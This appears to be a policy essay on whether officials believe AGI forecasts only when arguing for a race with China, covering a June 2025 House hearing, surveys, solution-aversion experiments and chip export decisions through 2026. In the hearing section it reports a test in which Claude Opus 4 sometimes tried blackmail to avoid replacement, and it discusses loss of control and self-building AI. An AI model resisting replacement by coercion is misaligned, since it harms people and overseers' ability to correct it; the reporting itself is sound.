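| Power supply for the race with China | 50 gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027 |
| State and federal AI laws | Powerful AI in "18 months or so"; later, in "single-digit years" |
| Standard safety tests | Ready within a year, before powerful AI arrives |
| AI companies' share of public costs | Powerful AI in "several years"; a conversation in "3 or 4 years or so" |

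The first three rows fit one timeline, since 18 months is also a single-digit number of years, but the last fits badly. Representative Jill Tokuda had asked whether companies like Anthropic should pay for the infrastructure they rely on, and had mentioned Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenue to offset lost jobs. Clark replied that if truly powerful systems existed in several years, it would be time for a fresh look at the changes they were causing. He described them with the same phrase about a country of geniuses that he had used for systems due in 18 months. He may have meant that the effects on society would come a year or two after the technology. Even so, that fresh look would begin in 2028 or 2029, well after the systems that made it necessary had arrived. This was the closest he came to using two timelines, and he did so in answer to a question about his industry's costs.

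Clark's timetable for safety was also tight. When Representative Ro Khanna asked whether outside experts should have to verify high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early to decide because the government and companies first had to design the tests, ideally within a year. That would have left Congress about six to nine months to make the tests mandatory before powerful AI arrived.

Clark was more confident about American companies than about Chinese ones. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, on learning that a fictional company planned to replace it, sometimes tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, whereas nobody would know if a Chinese model behaved the same way. Clark gave a reason for treating the two countries differently,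 but publishing a fault doesn't fix it. His answer to Representative Nathaniel Moran was better. He said that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally attempted blackmail, and that a country that ignored such problems would lose the race.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped to set up the Pentagon's AI centre, separated the two arguments by describing two races. One is a contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage, for which he recommended deregulation and stricter control of chips. The other is the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". For this second race, he wanted a classified government programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, and narrow talks with Beijing about safeguards if uncontrollable AI appeared imminent.

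Beall can favour both speed and caution without changing his forecast because he applies them to different levels of AI. But the same companies use the same chips and much the same models in both races. Deregulation that helps them sell better products also helps them approach superintelligence, unless somebody stops them at a chosen point. Beall named such a point, an AI able to build its own successors, but he asked only for government testing there and didn't say who would halt the work.

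Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, worried most about going too slowly. He suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks, but Abiri notes that two months earlier Xi Jinping had told the Politburo to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". Mahnken's case for speed didn't depend on superintelligence. He said it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop, and he feared that Chinese commanders might start a war because they overestimated what AI could do for them.

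Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, linked the race with China to loss of control more openly than any other member. He showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight a machine army, and said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. He then said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until it was known to be safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. This rule covered both countries, but his account of the danger mixed two threats. One was an AGI that obeyed the Communist Party and could spy on Americans for it, and the other was an AGI outside human control, like the machines in the film, that would threaten the party too.

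Tokuda asked about that second possibility, including whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone however careful America was. Tokuda also asked whether any country's mistake, including America's, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. If so, winning the race can't make America safe by itself. Tokuda had run out of time and asked for written answers, so no witness replied aloud.

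Moran, a Republican, said that America could win if it would "get out of the way" of its innovators. He then raised the possibility of AI that does its own research, sometimes in ways people can't control, and asked what red line China must not cross. Beall named AI that builds its successors, which would be a danger in any country. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line and concluded, "We have to win this race." He accepted that there was a race and that such AI was dangerous, but he treated the red line as a limit on China rather than on a kind of AI.

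Dusty Johnson, another Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He concluded, "We have got to win." He called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right would reduce the chance of winning. Clark answered that he saw no such trade-off so far, arguing that airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars. But he spoke to Khanna of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". The comparison with cars also works poorly for loss of control. A driver who pays for an airbag benefits from it, but an AI that escaped control could harm millions of people who had never bought anything from its maker, so customers alone may not pay for enough safety.

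Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, came closest of the members to race-only belief. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and he wanted America to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He spent the rest of his time on chips, energy and export controls and never mentioned loss of control. But he had only five minutes, and he didn't deny that risk.

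### Counting what members have said

In *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 study that cost a few hundred dollars, a researcher tried to cover all of Congress, not just the members who attend hearings. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, used the results to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity's existence, and how much they focused on competition with China. The researcher compared the scores with a measure of political ideology.

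Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of the 535 voting seats. Of the rest, the researcher named 21 as taking AGI seriously, about 4 per cent of Congress. They include ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders, so belief in AGI didn't follow party lines. The researcher labelled seven of the 21 as focused on the race and not on safety, though the label for one of them, Bruce Westerman, is only that he is "not necessarily" concerned about safety. Six of the seven are Republicans, and the other is Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. Because these groups are so small, changing a few labels would remove most of the difference between the parties.

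The scores are less precise than they look. GPT-4o didn't simply choose a number. The researcher took the probability that the model gave to each possible score and averaged them. If the model gave a 60 per cent probability to a score of 90 and 40 per cent to a score of 30, the member would receive

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

A score of 66 could therefore mean that the member has moderate views, or it could reflect the model's uncertainty between two very different readings of those views. The researcher calls the scores noisy, and checked some of them along with many of the quotations, finding that invented quotations were rare. Such checks can't find genuine statements that the search missed.

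The June 2025 hearing provides a small test of the list. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran are all listed as serious about both AGI and safety, which matches what they said at the hearing. Moran's label adds that he is still very focused on China, and Tokuda's includes a caution that it is based on very few statements. Torres isn't on the list, although he had told the same committee that superintelligence would probably decide which country became the century's superpower. The number of members who take AGI seriously is therefore probably higher than 21, and the number who have invoked it only for the race may be higher than seven.

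The scales also make it hard to tell silence from disagreement. On the China scale, a member gets 0 for never mentioning China or for thinking it irrelevant to AI, 50 for citing it among other motives, and 100 for citing it as the only one. The scale measures how much of a member's argument is about China, and a member with a high score could hold any forecast of AGI. On the existential scale, the instructions told GPT-4o to look for concern about "a risk to humanity—not just the US". A member who worried mainly about AI-assisted attacks on America could get a low score, as could one who had never spoken about danger.

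For these reasons, this evidence doesn't show that the seven members believe in AGI only when they talk about China. They seem to accept it then, but the study doesn't report that any of them denied it when they talked about safety. Nancy Mace, a Republican whom the researcher describes as concerned only about the race, said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She was ranking the risks, and someone can rank China first and still believe that AI might escape control.

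## Surveys and experiments on why belief follows policy preference

Counting public statements can show that a member of Congress brings up AGI only when the subject is China, but not why. Selective belief could have at least three causes. One is motivated belief, where people's preferences change their sincere estimate of how likely something is. Another is deliberate messaging, where people have a private estimate but say whatever helps their case. A third is inattention, where people have no settled estimate and never compare their statements from one day to the next.

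People who argue about AI risk often accuse their opponents of motivated belief. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning in that debate, includes the pessimists' claim that researchers and institutions deny the danger because it unsettles them. It also includes one speaker's theory that talk of extinction comes from prominent men in science who have usually been the smartest people around and now feel their status is threatened. Such accusations are hard to check because nobody can observe a motive directly, but an experiment can test for motivated belief by giving everyone the same evidence and changing only what they would like to be true.

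### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran experiments of this kind on climate change, air pollution and crime. Solution aversion is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some participants then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated a free-market remedy such as innovative green technology.

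Both versions gave the same temperature forecast. Duke University's press release for the paper, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, reports that 22 per cent of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. Cass Sunstein's column in the Bangor Daily News, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), gives the corresponding shares of Republicans who agreed with the UN's climate panel as 17 and 64 per cent. The two accounts seem to use different measures of agreement, but the gap is large in both.

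A follow-up study included only Republicans. Those with unusually strong free-market commitments were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings about air pollution when the proposed policy fit those commitments.

The crime study tested for the same bias among liberals. Participants read about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws as the remedy. When the remedy was looser laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. Campbell and Kay therefore expect anyone, not just conservatives, to doubt a problem whose usual remedy threatens something they value.

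The debate about AI has the same structure as these experiments, because one forecast, that superintelligence is near, is paired with two different remedies. The remedy is more data centres and fewer rules in the competition argument, and licences, tests or a pause in the safety argument. Someone who dislikes regulation therefore has a motive to believe the forecast when it is used to argue for competition and doubt it when it is used to argue for safety, while someone who dislikes arms races has the opposite motive.

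But the experiments don't show selective belief in any one person. Each participant saw one remedy and gave one answer, so the contradiction appears only between groups. The samples were also small, ranging from 120 to 188 people. Even if the climate experiment had 188 participants, divided evenly by party and remedy, only 47 Republicans would have read each version. With groups of that size, a measured gap of 33 points is compatible with a true gap of about 15 to 50 points.

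Participants may also have had a sensible reason for their doubts, because the remedy proposed alongside a claim is evidence of who is making it. A Republican who reads a temperature forecast next to a carbon tax proposal may suspect that an advocate of the tax chose the figure, and trust it less. That would be a judgement about the source, not wishful thinking. People who hear about superintelligence from a company seeking subsidies, or from a campaigner seeking a ban, can reason in the same way.

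### Later tests

In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) extended Campbell and Kay's earlier work. In four experiments, they took issues on which Americans did not divide by party and paired them with liberal or conservative remedies. The pairing made the parties disagree about how serious the issue was. Some people played down the problem because they disliked the remedy, while others exaggerated it because they liked the remedy ("solution attraction"). Zero-sum thinking, the belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss, helped drive the effect.

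Solution attraction could explain the other half of selective belief about AI. An official who already wants cheaper energy and lighter rules may find a race to superintelligence more believable because it would justify both. But Kafka and colleagues measured how much concern and priority people thought an issue deserved, and someone can become more concerned about AI without changing their estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

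No independent team appears to have repeated the 2014 climate experiment exactly with a large sample. The nearest large test, Stoetzer and Zimmermann's *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (2024), found no effect among 4,000 American adults. The journal accepted their plan before they collected data, so they could not choose their analysis to fit the results. About 800 people could take $20 from a climate donation and keep it, while another 800 could only divide $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming.

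If people bend their beliefs to excuse selfish behaviour, those who could take the money should have guessed that more scientists were doubtful. About 41 per cent of them took it, so many had something to excuse. The group that could take the money guessed 33.3 scientists on average, compared with 35.6 in the other group. This small difference was in the opposite of the predicted direction and could easily have been chance. The result makes it unlikely that the temptation raised the average guess by even one scientist.

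In another part of the study, participants chose between an accurate video about climate change and one that played it down. About half chose the slanted video, whether or not they could take the money.

These results count against the idea that people distort their beliefs whenever it suits them. They count less against solution aversion, because wanting to keep $20 is a different and weaker motive than opposing a carbon tax. Stoetzer and Zimmermann also paid participants for accurate guesses, and politicians receive no such payment when they speak at a press conference.

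A 2024 project to repeat online experiments failed to reproduce both *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) and *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*. Neither study tested solution aversion, but the failures give more reason for caution because they show how fragile findings from online experiments on politics and the environment can be. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) revisited a highly cited 2011 paper, which found that dire messages about climate change reduced scepticism when they came with solutions and increased it when they didn't, though only among some people. They note that psychologists disagree about whether combining dire warnings with solutions strengthens or weakens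 belief in climate change.

The effect may also depend on the country. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, found that Americans on the left and right largely agree about how bad a problem is for the person who has it, but disagree about how severe it is for society and whether the government should prioritize it. Solution aversion would produce that pattern, since it is easier to doubt that burglary is common than that it is unpleasant. But Blumenau and Lauderdale did not find this pattern in the United Kingdom.

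### Solution aversion and AI

Campbell and Kay attached different remedies to one climate forecast, but no published experiment seems to have done the same with a forecast of superintelligence. Surveys do show that concern about AI is correlated with policy preferences. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought current rules were not strict enough had a 59.8 per cent chance of expressing strong concern, compared with 28.7 per cent for people who thought the rules appropriate.

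People may want stricter rules because they are concerned, or feel less concerned because they dislike rules. Researchers often assume that concern comes first. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a survey of 1,099 American adults to predict support for regulation from perceived risk. A survey taken at one moment would give much the same results if opposition to regulation lowered perceived risk. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) acknowledged this problem when they found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, and named solution aversion as a plausible explanation.

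If solution aversion were already shaping public opinion on AI, people on the right should be noticeably less supportive of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no such difference in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, and this preference did not vary with their position from left to right. Those who saw AI as risky and unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly.

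That finding fits a public in which few people have yet connected AI to their politics, though that could change. Kafka and colleagues' experiments suggest that a neutral issue can divide people once it is tied to a partisan remedy, and something similar may be happening among American legislators. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators compromised easily at first, partly because they deferred to nonpartisan experts. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and the debate moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The study names preferred policy tools as one of four possible triggers of partisan conflict. It is the closest research to a test of solution aversion among officials, but it measures disagreement over bills,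 and legislators who agree about the danger can still disagree on a bill.

### The 2019 experiment on arms-race messages

An older American experiment tested whether arguments about a race with China change what people want. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling company YouGov carried out in June 2018. The experiment appears in one chapter, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every participant read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

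- A nationalist article said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article about risk said that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

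On average, people weakly agreed with both. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. It is unclear from the report whether that figure is a share of the people or of the answer scale. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was beginning. The Hawking article gave the same warning of war as the Musk article but didn't have the same effect, so the warning alone can't explain the result.

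The experiment is dated, having taken place more than four years before ChatGPT was released. It also measured support for policies but didn't test whether the articles changed participants' forecasts. Participants in the wider survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 54 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. If the nationalist article had raised that estimate and the Musk article had lowered it, that would have been direct evidence that the argument people read influences their forecasts.

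### What Americans want from AI now

More recent polls find wide support for an American lead in AI. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 10 out of 10, and 38 per cent rated their concern about China taking the lead at 10. On each question, 72 per cent chose 6 or higher.

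People who said they were more familiar with AI tended to value American leadership more, but they were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that people value an American lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and fear a Chinese lead because of how they feel about China. If so, many people who fear losing the race are not relying on any forecast of superintelligence, and would also dislike China leading in batteries or aircraft. But familiarity with chatbots and self-driving cars is a poor measure of what people expect from AI in 2030, so RAND's explanation is only one possibility.

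A year later, an American lead in AI seemed to matter less to the public. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43 per cent considered such a lead extremely or very important. The share was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats, and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely as people under 30 to say so.

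Most of the apparent fall from 72 to 43 per cent may come from the answer scales. RAND counted everyone above the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale, while Pew's figure covers only the top two of its verbal answers. Another 34 per cent told Pew that leading was somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 per cent. Politicians can therefore quote either 77 or 43 per cent from the same survey, depending on whether they want to show that the public cares about the race.

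*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes polling by Change Research that, unlike the previous two polls, asked people whether they would give something up. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might hand the lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, although their support was weaker than that of Democrats and independents. In March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, but a majority in the same survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

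| Poll | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is for America to lead, from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or higher |
| Pew, June 2026 | How important it is for America to lead, in words | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules, even if America might lose the lead | Majority for stricter rules |

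Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities at once. That is probably true of many, but two majorities don't have to consist of the same people. If shares *a* and *b* of voters hold two views, the share holding both is at least

*a* + *b* − 1.

Swartz's article doesn't give the percentages for the two majorities, and if each were 55 per cent, as few as 10 per cent of respondents might belong to both. The 2018 survey is more informative because it compared each person's answers. The correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was −0.05, so knowing someone's view of one policy was almost no help in predicting their view of the other. Of those who agreed with cooperation, 29 per cent also agreed with investment.

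People can want both an American lead and strict rules without contradicting themselves. They may expect powerful AI and fear both a Chinese victory and an accident, as a consistent believer does, or they may just like winning and dislike scams. The choice Change Research offered also assumes that stricter rules could make America lose its lead, which many supporters of such rules deny.

Sponsorship also complicates the interpretation of polls. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. More people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Unlike Change Research's question, this comparison doesn't show which goal people would give up,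 because they could agree with both statements. Some changes in wording make little difference. In the 2018 survey, people gave much the same answers about whether the technology needs careful management when the question mentioned AI, robots or both (Center for the Governance of AI, *Additional data analysis results*).

To detect selective belief, a survey would need questions about probability. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes close. Respondents estimated, from 0 to 100 per cent, the chance that an AI arms race would lead to war between the United States and China "in the next decade or two". They then estimated the chance that an advantage in AI would tilt global power towards authoritarianism over the same period, for example because a dictatorship built "radically advanced AI" first. One more question, on the chance that such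 AI will exist at all, would let researchers check whether each person's answers are consistent.

### Telling the causes apart

Motivated belief, deliberate messaging and inattention can all produce the same pair of contradictory quotations, but changing the conditions of a survey or experiment should affect each differently.

| Test | Motivated belief | Deliberate messaging | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
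| Attach a different remedy to the same forecast and ask anonymously | Estimate moves in line with the person's politics | Estimate stays put | Estimate may move, but with no political pattern |
| Compare private records with public statements | They match | They differ | Neither contains a settled estimate |
| Ask about China and safety side by side | Gap may survive, with a new excuse for it | Gap closes or the speaker avoids giving a number | Gap mostly closes |

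Campbell and Kay's participants had no audience to persuade or bill to defeat, so their answers were probably not deliberate messaging. Some may still have used the survey to show loyalty to their side. Paying participants for accurate answers, as Stoetzer and Zimmermann did, reduces that temptation.

Inattention is probably common among the general public. A third of the people in Pew's survey weren't sure whether America or China was ahead in AI, and people with no view on that are unlikely to have a careful timeline for superintelligence. Inattention is a much weaker excuse for an official who has spent years on AI policy.

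*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that officials and AI companies deliberately use national-security rhetoric to avoid regulation. Its evidence shows that the national-security argument is useful to them and that some of them prepared it in advance, as Zuckerberg did in his notes for his 2018 testimony. But people also prepare arguments they believe. To show that a speaker was insincere, a critic would need evidence such as an internal forecast that contradicted the public one, or a record of an official privately calling the race a sales pitch while publicly demanding a Manhattan Project.

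### From survey volunteers to officials

Even a perfectly reliable experiment on the public would leave doubt about whether its results apply to senators and chief executives. They know more, have staff to correct them and must defend their answers in public, which could make them more consistent. But their careers, and in some cases their fortunes, depend on which policy wins, so they could also have a stronger motive to believe whatever supports the policy they prefer.

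Expertise may not stop people from fitting their beliefs to their policy preferences. According to *Reasoning about climate change*, Americans with greater numerical ability disagree more along party lines about climate change than other Americans do. A popular explanation is that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe, but they may also have heard more of their own party's arguments. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. This finding concerns the preferences of well-off members of the public, and we can infer little from it about how a minister or an executive forms a forecast.

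An experiment on officials would also run into a shortage of officials. Suppose a researcher asks one group for the probability of superintelligence by 2030 after a passage about China, and another group after a passage about a licensing bill. The guesses in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's study had a standard deviation of about 31 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If officials' estimates vary as much, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points requires about

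*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 31² / *d*² ≈ 15,000 / *d*²

people in each group. Detecting a shift of 5 points would take 600 officials per group. The 129 legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey could reveal only a shift of about 15 points, and all 535 voting members of Congress one of about 7 or 8.

Researchers could ask each official both questions, a few weeks apart and in random order. This would require far fewer people because they could compare each person's second answer with the first. If they promised half the officials confidentiality and told the other half that their names would appear beside their answers, the study could also show how much of the gap came from officials adjusting their answers for an audience.

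## Whether governments and companies act on the belief they state

Even a well-designed survey of officials would measure only what they say. Decisions about chip sales, security and product releases involve trade-offs, so they give some idea of how seriously a government or company takes its own forecast.

Suppose a government expects superintelligence within about three years and thinks the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage. It would stop selling its rival the chips needed to build it, and would pay for enough inspectors to catch smugglers. It would make its AI companies guard their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because a spy who copied them could wipe out the country's lead. It would also test its most capable systems for loss of control, since a country gains nothing from a superintelligence it can't direct.

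American spending in 2025 didn't fit that description. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that November that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, had about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was then offering individual researchers as much as $1 billion. Alexander put the combined budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $20 million a year. He considered California's SB 53 the country's strictest law on AI cybersecurity. It makes large developers report how they protect their model weights, and its supporters were mainly worried about safety, not China.

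### Chip sales and safety laws compared

Alexander's essay measures safety laws and chip sales on one scale, computing power. He credited the United States with ten times as much of it as China. The main safety bills of 2025 required the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangerous results and leave whistleblowers alone. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, or a thousandth of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the full cost to about 1 per cent, and he allowed another 1 per cent for later demands such as outside audits. If a law raises training costs by a share *c*, a tenfold lead becomes

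10 / (1 + *c*), which is about 9.8 when *c* = 0.02.

He wrote that large chip sales would shrink a lead from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. Yet some of the people who warned most loudly that safety laws would mean losing the race supported those sales or ignored them.

His figures for chip sales come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours strict controls. The institute estimated how much AI computing power each country would add in 2026. It studied the B30A, a proposed chip for the Chinese market with half the performance of Nvidia's best model at about half the price.

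| American chips reaching China in 2026 | American lead in added computing power |
|---|---|
| None | 31 times |
| Smuggled chips only | 11 to 12 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times |

Alexander's "about two" comes from the last row, which assumes that China would stockpile chips as aggressively as it stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. The row above uses China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls and leaves the United States with a lead of three or four times. Alexander mentioned only the larger sale in his comparison, though either sale would do far more damage than a 2 per cent rise in costs.

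He also compared two different quantities, America's tenfold lead in total computing power and the institute's figures for what each country would add in one year. If America began with 10 units and China with 1, and America added 13 during the year (roughly the growth the institute expected in Nvidia's installed chips), a two-to-one ratio in new chips would give China another 6.5. America's total lead would then be 23 to 7.5, or about three to one, which is still a steep fall for a single year.

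A more serious weakness is that Alexander's estimate covers only light safety laws. He equates a tenfold lead in computing power with one to two years, so a delay can be converted into a reduction in that lead. A licensing law that held up every new model for three months would shrink a tenfold lead to between 5.6 and 7.5, but only if it delayed research as well as sales. The 2025 bills required no government approval. Still, it is reasonable to claim that a strict licensing system could eliminate much of America's lead, and Alexander's figure of 9.8 doesn't refute that claim.

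### What the United States decided

Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weak chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In July the administration said in its AI Action Plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". In August, according to the Institute for Progress, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest design, Blackwell, with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent.

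He approved the H200 instead. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell, and is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Until January 2026, BIS in effect presumed it would refuse such sales. It then began to judge them case by case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) explains. Sellers had to show that the exports wouldn't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. That month, Congress also took more interest in stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) said the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what the United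 States wanted.

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records public. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

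The records, dated May, list the chips as approved but not shipped. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

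Meanwhile the government was closing other routes. On 31 May BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says such companies may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without one for 18 months, though Trump officials dispute that the gap existed. On 16 November BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Huang was back in the job by the end of the month after Trump vouched for him (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

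By then Congress was close to overruling the administration. The push to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill had begun by July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on it. Lawmakers said in November that the Nvidia affair had made such laws more likely to pass, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the three measures. The main one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months but leave H200 sales to be decided case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

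This record reflects more than one person's views. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. In November, consistent with that warning, he complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump told reporters that the delay might have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and Tang quotes him as saying, "I understand both sides of it." Trump had said that whoever wins with AI wins, so this was a relaxed response to the possible loss of the most important equipment in the contest. He flew to Asia the same day and met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

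### The computing gap in late 2026

Estimates of the existing gap vary with what the analyst counts. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is a lead of about three to one, and it widens when chip quality is included because American chips are better. The Institute for Progress estimated a fivefold American advantage in AI supercomputers. Alexander's tenfold figure is close to Parrack's 2026 figure of ninefold.

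The institute's method can also show what the approved chips would do. Its figures imply that one B300, Nvidia's flagship, does the work of about 3.8 H100s, and an H200 has roughly the same processing power as an H100. The 879,868 approved chips therefore equal about 232,000 B300s. The institute expected American companies to make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, with three-quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China staying in the United States. If *x* million B300-equivalents reach China legally or by smuggling, and production doesn't rise to replace them, the American lead in new computing power is

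0.75 × (6.89 − *x*) / (0.167 + *x*).

| Licensed chips reaching China | Lead without smuggling | Lead with smuggling at the 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 times | 11 times |
| About 60,000 (Nvidia's third-quarter sales, at $40,000 a chip) | 28 times | 11 times |
| 879,868 (all approved) | 13 times | 7 times |
| 3.4 million (all requested) | 4 times | 3 times |

A safety law would have to raise American training costs by about 60 to 150 per cent to shrink the lead as much as delivering every approved chip would. Nvidia's actual sales shrank it about as much as a rise of 4 to 10 per cent would. Alexander's comparison therefore holds in a weaker form. The huge sales he feared hadn't happened by December 2026, but even one quarter of modest sales probably reduced the United States' lead more than the safety laws he described would.

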